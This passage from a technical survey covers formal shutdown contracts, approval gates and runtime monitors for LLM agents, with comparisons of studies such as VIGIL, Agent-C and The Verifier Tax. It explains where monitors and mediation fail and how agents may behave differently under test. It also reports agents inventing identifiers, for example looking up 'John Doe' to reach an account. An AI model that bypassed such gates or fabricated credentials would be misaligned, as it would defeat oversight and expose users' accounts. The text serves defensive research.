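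Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks, and none met the whole contract. One has no approval step before actions, so the clauses about approval don't apply to it. No framework had promised the contract as a formal specification, so Khan describes the failures as a mismatch with what the features' names and documentation imply. The results apply to particular releases from 2026, and later releases may behave differently.

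The third clause is weaker than the "exactly once" guarantee common in software documentation. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, explains that the safety part means "at most once", and that a separate liveness requirement has to ensure the action happens at all. Approvals need their own version of the rule, because a system can use one approval twice even if the action happens only once, leaving its record of approvals wrong even though its record of actions is right.

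All four clauses of the stop contract are safety properties, so a system that leaves an action waiting forever for approval can satisfy them.

### What the check of the repair covers

Khan's repair is a separate program, SoundGate. A tool submits each action to the gate and performs it only if the gate releases it. The gate holds actions that await approval and blocks those that a human has rejected, those it has already released and those from a cancelled run.

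Khan modelled this logic in TLA+ and checked every order in which submissions, decisions, cancellations and run closures can occur. The largest model has four runs with three possible actions each, giving 74,805,201 distinct states. Checking it took about 29 minutes and found no violations. The invariants require, among other things, that no action is both released and rejected, and that no action awaiting a decision already has one.

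The model has exactly 93⁴ states. This fits the design, in which runs share no data, so the model behaves like four independent copies of a 93-state system. The count is large mainly because of state explosion, not because the gate is complicated. A separate machine-checked proof covers any number of runs and actions.

These results are about a model of the gate. To compare it with the real code, Khan ran both on 12 million random operations and found no difference. For a small version with 729 states, he compared them on every operation in every state. This is good evidence that the code matches the model, but Khan doesn't claim to have proved it. The checking found real errors, including one where a late rejection could leave an action recorded as both released and rejected.

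The gate also cannot recall an action after releasing it. If a stop command arrives while a payment is waiting for the bank's reply, the payment may still go through. Preventing this would require a fence at the bank, and even that would not undo a payment the bank had already accepted.

### Complete mediation

Khan's guarantee depends on complete mediation, so every action with an outside effect has to go through the gate. We can write the basic form of this assumption as a precedence formula:

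∀e (¬act(e) W released(e))

The TLA+ model contains only actions that reach the gate, so checking it does not establish this formula. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool can act without permission even though every proof about the gate is still correct.

Khan describes several ways to support the assumption. The simplest is a programming convention that sends every tool call through a small piece of connecting code. A program can scan the source code for calls that skip this step, but it will miss some. The strongest option is to have the operating system block every other route to the outside. If a developer forgets to connect a tool this way, the tool then produces an error message instead of an unapproved action, which alerts the developer to the mistake.

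The right restrictions depend on what the agent does. Khan's network restrictions suit e-mails and payments, but not local file deletion, which sends nothing over the network. If the example agent deletes local files, the operating system must also limit which folders its tools may change. Khan tested this kind of restriction too.

Zhu and Wang's protocol relies on the same assumption across several services. If a sink is missing from the frozen list, it has no fence, and the verifier may return "quiescent" while that sink still accepts actions.

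### Replacing "off" in the example agent

Suppose the example agent sends each approved batch of files to a storage service and waits for it to finish before returning to plan. Work can then remain in the service's queue only if the stop command arrives during a deletion. The states plan, ask and granted keep their steps. The state delete now leads to plan or to a new state, interrupted, and four other states replace stopping and off:

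| State | Situation | Label | States that can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopping | a stop command has arrived and no batch is unfinished | stop | quiet |
| interrupted | a stop command has arrived during a batch | stop | exited |
| exited | the agent's process has ended but part of the batch remains | exited | exited, late, quiet |
| late | the service deletes the rest of the batch | exited, delete | quiet |
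| quiet | the process has ended and nothing can act under the old authority | exited, quiet | quiet |

The old label "off" has become two labels, "exited" and the stronger "quiet". The formulas in the left column were all true of the original agent:

| Original formula | Replacement | Is the replacement true of the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| G(stop → G ¬delete) | G(quiet → G ¬delete) | yes |
| G(stop → F off) | G(stop → F quiet) | no |
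| AG EF off | AG EF quiet | yes |
| AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F quiet | no |
| ¬off W stop | ¬exited W stop | yes |
| G(off → G off) | G(quiet → G quiet) | yes |

The new model violates G(stop → G ¬delete) on the run plan → ask → granted → delete → interrupted → exited → late. The formula that replaces it is weaker because it permits deletions between the stop command and quiescence. An owner who cannot accept those deletions needs a storage service that abandons a batch as soon as the command arrives.

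G(stop → F exited) is true, so the process always ends after a stop, but G(stop → F quiet) fails on the path that stays in exited forever. It would be true under a fairness assumption that the service eventually finishes or cancels the batch, but the owner would then be relying on a service that somebody else may run. AG EF quiet is true without this assumption, but only because the model has a step from exited to quiet and a way for the service to finish the batch.

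The human can no longer always force a complete stop. In the exited state, only the storage service's moves affect whether the system becomes quiet, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F quiet is false, while ⟨⟨H, service⟩⟩F quiet is true. To force a stop from that state, the human needs the service's cooperation or control over a fence at the service.

The rule against unrequested shutdown should use the weaker label, exited. If an agent exits to avoid a task and leaves work in a queue, it has not become quiet, so it satisfies ¬quiet W stop but violates ¬exited W stop. In general, a requirement that the agent stop should use the stronger label, and a ban on stopping should use the weaker one.

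Unlike G(off → G off), G(quiet → G quiet) also suits an agent that the owner may restart, provided that "quiet" refers to one version of the agent's authority, because a restarted agent works under a new version. The rule against later deletions then needs version numbers too:

G(quiet₁ → G ¬delete₁)

Once version 1 is quiet, nothing can delete a file under version 1, although the restarted agent may delete files under version 2.

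## Measuring and monitoring a policy that cannot be checked exhaustively

A proof about the software around an agent does not show which of the allowed actions the language model will choose. An engineer can run the agent many times to estimate how often it violates a rule, and can also monitor each run and block actions that would violate a rule. Both methods can use the same formulas as model checking, but they give different kinds of assurance.

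### Probabilities in place of paths

In a Markov chain, where every step has a fixed probability, the PCTL formula P≥0.99(F off) means that the agent reaches off with probability at least 0.99, and the query P=?(F off) returns the probability itself.

Suppose the operator of the faulty variant presses stop again after every deletion, and each press stops the agent with independent probability 0.9:

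| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| stopping | off with probability 0.9, delete with probability 0.1 |
| delete | stopping with probability 1 |
| off | off with probability 1 |

The first three presses all fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so three presses stop the agent with probability 0.999. The probability that n presses all fail is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so under endless pressing the agent stops with probability 1. But GF stop → F off is still false, because an LTL formula must hold on every path, including the probability-0 path stopping, delete, stopping, delete, …, where every press fails.

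A stopping probability of 1 also does not constrain what happens before the agent stops. In this chain, the probability that the agent deletes nothing after the first press, P=?(G ¬delete), is only 0.9.

The figure of 0.999 depends on the presses being independent. If one agent in ten has a broken stop handler and the rest always obey, a single press still works with probability 0.9, but pressing three times or a thousand times does not raise that probability. The result for endless pressing also requires a success rate that does not fall toward zero. An agent that obeys the first press with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on has a positive chance of stopping at each press, yet it runs forever with probability about 0.29.

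In a finite Markov chain the probabilities are fixed, so they cannot fade in this way, and AG EF off guarantees that the agent reaches off with probability 1. This gives some support for using AG EF off as a shutdown requirement, but only if the agent actually takes the step to off with a fixed positive probability.

In a Markov decision process, where the probabilities depend on the agent's choices, a PCTL bound has to hold for every policy. If the agent can choose in the state "stopping" between trying to exit and continuing to delete, the lowest probability of eventually reaching "off" is 0 and the highest is 1, so P≥0.99(F off) is false. Engineers can assign probabilities to things they can measure, such as how often a network loses a command, and leave the agent's choices nondeterministic.

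### What a batch of test runs supports

Suppose an agent obeys the stop command in all of 300 independent test runs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound would be about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

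With a 1% bound on the failure rate, an owner who sends 1,000 stop commands a day could still see ten of them fail daily. A test of 300 runs is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, the chance of missing it is 97%.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If every run uses the same prompt and the model always gives the same answer, 300 runs provide no more information than one. If the agent deletes only a few small files in the test, the bound does not cover a job where it deletes ten thousand. The bound also does not cover an attacker who looks for inputs the tester left out, or an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

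Every test run also needs a time limit, so the tester can estimate the probability that the agent turns off within 60 seconds, but not the probability that it eventually turns off (F off).

### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

Test runs can also supply the probabilities for a model. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns Markov chains from recorded runs and uses them to predict violations. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

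Domain experts first choose a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of these facts is a state of the chain. A program then counts the steps between states in the recorded runs. Of the 184 recorded steps that began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, 31 led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%.

Rare steps may be missing from the recordings, so the program adds 1 to the count of every step that the experts consider possible. Suppose the file-deleting agent went from stopping to off in all 100 recorded stops. If the experts also consider a deletion possible in the stopping state, its estimated probability is (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%. If they rule it out, the estimate is 0. The experts therefore have to decide whether the software resembles the example agent or the faulty variant, which they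 can't determine from recordings without such a deletion.

While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The agent may ignore the warning.

Wang and Wei tested this on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The monitored runs in the table use a threshold of 0.9.

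| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| warn the agent | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Stopping the agent made it much safer mainly by preventing most of its work.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe drive, so its warnings could not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

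The method guarantees that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence. For the property that the monitor checks, the guarantee requires between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs. Wang and Wei used 30 for each task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover their experiments.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current state in the chain, but a language model's next action can depend on everything it has read. More recordings do not fix the resulting error, because it comes from the choice of states. Warnings can also change the agent's behaviour, but the chain is not updated after deployment. AgentGuard, which Roham Koohestani described in 2025, instead learns a Markov decision process and updates it while the agent runs.

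### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Runtime monitoring checks the agent's current run. A program turns the temporal-logic formula into an automaton, which reads the agent's events one at a time. *LogicGuard* (2025) does this for agents that carry out household tasks or play Minecraft, checking each proposed action against LTL rules.

After each event, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. The formula is satisfied if it will be true however the run continues, violated if it will be false however the run continues, and undecided otherwise. The automaton for ¬delete W approved, which we used in the product search, has one state for each verdict: cleared (satisfied), violated, and waiting (undecided).

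| Formula | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬delete W approved | yes, at the first approval | yes, at a deletion before any approval |
| G(stop → G ¬delete) | no | yes, at a deletion after a stop command |
| F off | yes, when the agent turns off | no |
| G(stop → F off) | no | no |
| G(stop → F≤3 off) | no | yes, when three steps pass without off |

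A monitor for G(stop → F off) is useless because it always returns "undecided". An agent that has not yet responded to a stop command may still turn off, and an agent that has obeyed every command so far may ignore the next one. Adding a deadline for turning off makes violations detectable.

Wang and Wei monitor deadlines with a countdown. For a limit of K steps, the count starts at K when the trigger occurs without the required response, and falls by one at each further step without it. The monitor reports a violation if the response is still missing one step after the count reaches 0. It therefore accepts a response K + 1 steps after the trigger, although their formula allows only K. In one of their traffic rules, a car near a red light has 0.2 seconds to stop, but the monitor allows 0.3. An engineer can test a monitor, which is a small program, on short hand-written runs, just as they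 can test a formula.

### What a monitor can enforce

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) cites Fred Schneider's classic result that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a run and stop it. To prevent a violation, the monitor must also check each action before it takes effect, and it depends on complete mediation.

A monitor that can detect a missed deadline cannot always enforce it. If an agent has not turned off within three steps of a stop command, a monitor that can kill the process can shut it down. But if a human has not answered a request within 24 hours, stopping the agent does not produce an answer.

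For tasks that end, a monitor can enforce some uses of "eventually" by controlling when the task can end. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), an agent signals the end of a task with a call named "done", and the system blocks this call while any duty is open. If the duty is to book a trip, "eventually book" becomes "not done until booked", which is a safety property. An agent that never books and never tries to finish still satisfies this property.

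Monitoring each rule separately can miss a violation that has become unavoidable. Suppose an agent must archive a file before the task ends, and cannot archive it after deleting it. If the agent deletes the file first, each rule on its own is still undecided, but no continuation satisfies both. Anand and colleagues avoid this by turning the rules for the order of calls into a single game between the agent and its environment. The system then blocks any call after which a violation is certain.

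Other requirements cannot be checked from one run because it contains too little information. A run in which the agent plans for an hour doesn't show whether the agent could have been switched off, so the run cannot settle whether AG EF off holds. Checking a hyperproperty takes at least two runs, and *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) lists hyperproperties among the requirements that its rule language cannot express. Comparing stored runs can reveal that the same alerts led to different presses, but it cannot prove that this will never happen.

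*SoK* (2026) notes that LTL with past operators cannot express a bound on the rate of false alarms in a rolling window. A monitor can easily calculate this rate, but the engineer has to write the rule in a language with arithmetic.

### Five enforcement systems

AgentSpec, Agent-C, VIGIL, AgentLTL and MENTOR all apply rules to an agent's tool calls while it runs. They differ in how much of the run a rule can refer to and in what happens after a rejection.

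AgentSpec's rules concern single steps, which is enough for "never delete this folder" but not for many rules about earlier events. Li and colleagues describe an agent for self-driving cars that estimates how the camera moves and passes the estimate to another program without validating it. Each call is acceptable by itself. VIGIL records which call produced the estimate and which one used it, so it can detect that the estimate was not validated in between.

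VIGIL and Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C translate their rules into queries for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions on numbers, text and other data can all be true together. VIGIL runs a query before each call and blocks the call if it breaks a rule. Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing the call. It can go back and replace a single argument if the model is open-weight, but it has to request a new call if the model is closed.

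MENTOR also recommends the agent's next step. If a manual requires a distance check before a booking and the agent hasn't done one, the system blocks the booking and recommends the check. Language models translate the manual into rules in advance and label the tools' outputs during the run. An error in either step can cause a wrong verdict, even though the evaluation of the rules is deterministic.

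AgentLTL tests two milder responses. In the first, the system blocks a call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This response measures whether the agent heeds the warning, but it does not enforce the rule. In the second, the system ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| System | Rules | Point of intervention | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
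| AgentSpec | conditions on single steps | before a call runs | τ-bench, open-weight models, run by Kamath and colleagues | 82.27% conformance, against 37.79% with no guard |
| Agent-C | order of calls, arguments and stored data | while the model writes the call | the same | 100% conformance |
| VIGIL | order of calls and flow of data, compiled from a skill's documentation | before a call runs | 152 labelled runs | found 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct |
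| AgentLTL | first-order LTL on finite traces | before a call runs, with "eventually" judged at the end | 12 artificial procedures, seven models | warnings raised compliance for five models |
| MENTOR | LTL for order, SMT for arguments | before a call runs, or while the model writes it | three benchmarks in eight domains | small open-weight models complied more often than unguarded proprietary ones |

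Most of these tests measure different things, so we cannot use the results to rank the systems. We should expect Agent-C to score 100%, because it blocks every call its own rules reject. VIGIL's figures measure how well it recognises violations, including how well it translates documentation and raw events. It also found 34 violations in 216 runs of published skills, one of which exposed a defect in NVIDIA's skill specifications.

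Elkoussy and Perez found that intervention can reduce compliance, which they score as the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. Warnings raised the score from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lowered it from 0.874 to 0.829 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Ending the run gave the lowest score of the three settings for three of the seven models, partly because a run that ends early cannot complete its remaining required steps. They also warn that stopping halfway through a procedure can do harm, for example by leaving a transaction incomplete.

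### The verifier tax

An agent that obeys every rule may still fail at its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both policy compliance and task success on 2,970 runs of the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. It counted a success as safe only if the agent reached the right final state without breaking the policy.

The experiments used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline, the model's calls ran without review. In the other two designs, the same model planned, proposed an action and then verified that action. One version of the verifier had general instructions, and the other also had the policy rules. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

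The table compares the baseline with the policy verifier.

| Model and tasks | Success, baseline | Success, verifier | Safe success, baseline | Safe success, verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
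| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Sah and colleagues report that the highest rate of safe success in any setting was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general verifier. Yet the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals by GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. They conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents cannot find a safe alternative.

This conclusion is doubtful because the agents also almost never succeeded safely in the baseline without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. Rejections also had little effect on success. Among runs with a verifier, 18.7% of those with only rejections succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither rejections nor tool errors. The verifier's clear drawback was the extra computation it required. Forced acceptance after three rejections mattered little, since it occurred in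 only 28 runs, one of which succeeded.

Most violations came from identifiers that the agent had made up. In one retail run, the customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. An audit found this kind of violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. But the verifier was prompted to approve every search for a user, including lookups like this one. The 94.1% figure probably excludes these lookups, because the study contains only about 2,500 rejections, far too few to be 94% of a set that includes them.

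The audit may also have been too strict. It counted identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, taken literally, includes an order number the customer typed.

Kamath and colleagues found the opposite effect on the same benchmark, also counting only tasks that the agent completes within the policy. With Agent-C, this share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Both models are far stronger than the ones Sah and colleagues used, but that does not fully explain the different results, because the share also rose from 25.52% to 53.31% on retail tasks for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

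Agent-C evaluates formal rules with a solver, while Sah and colleagues used a language model to evaluate its own proposal. Agent-C also steers the model towards a compliant call during generation, instead of having it make a new plan based on a critique.

The two studies also differ in what they accept as safe. Agent-C's rule for viewing orders requires the user found by email to own the order. This stops the agent from using John Doe's identity to view someone else's order, but it doesn't require the customer to have supplied the email address. A run that passes this rule could therefore fail the audit.

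Sah and colleagues propose to close this gap by rejecting any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. A practical version would also accept identifiers from the customer's own messages:

G ∀x (uses(x) → O seen(x))

Here O means "at some point up to now", and "seen" covers both sources. This is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. The monitor would block the John Doe lookup, but not a lookup using an identifier that an attacker had planted in a document the agent read.

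### How strong the evidence is

The August 2026 review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies and grades the evidence in this field with GRADE, a method from medicine. Seven of its nine main claims received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

The review calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. It cites Wang and Wei, who measured a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour when their monitor warned the household agent. It adds that guarantees from such monitors cover only single steps or short horizons.

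The review treats the verifier tax as the most consequential finding in the field, but notes that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication. It rates the risk of bias as moderate for that study and for AgentSpec, and as high for *AgentVerify*. The review attributes the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes around the blocked actions. However, the baseline figures suggest that agents were already taking those routes when nothing was blocked.

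The main search ended on 29 May 2026, before VIGIL, AgentLTL and MENTOR appeared, so the grades do not cover them. The results for those three systems come from the researchers who built them.
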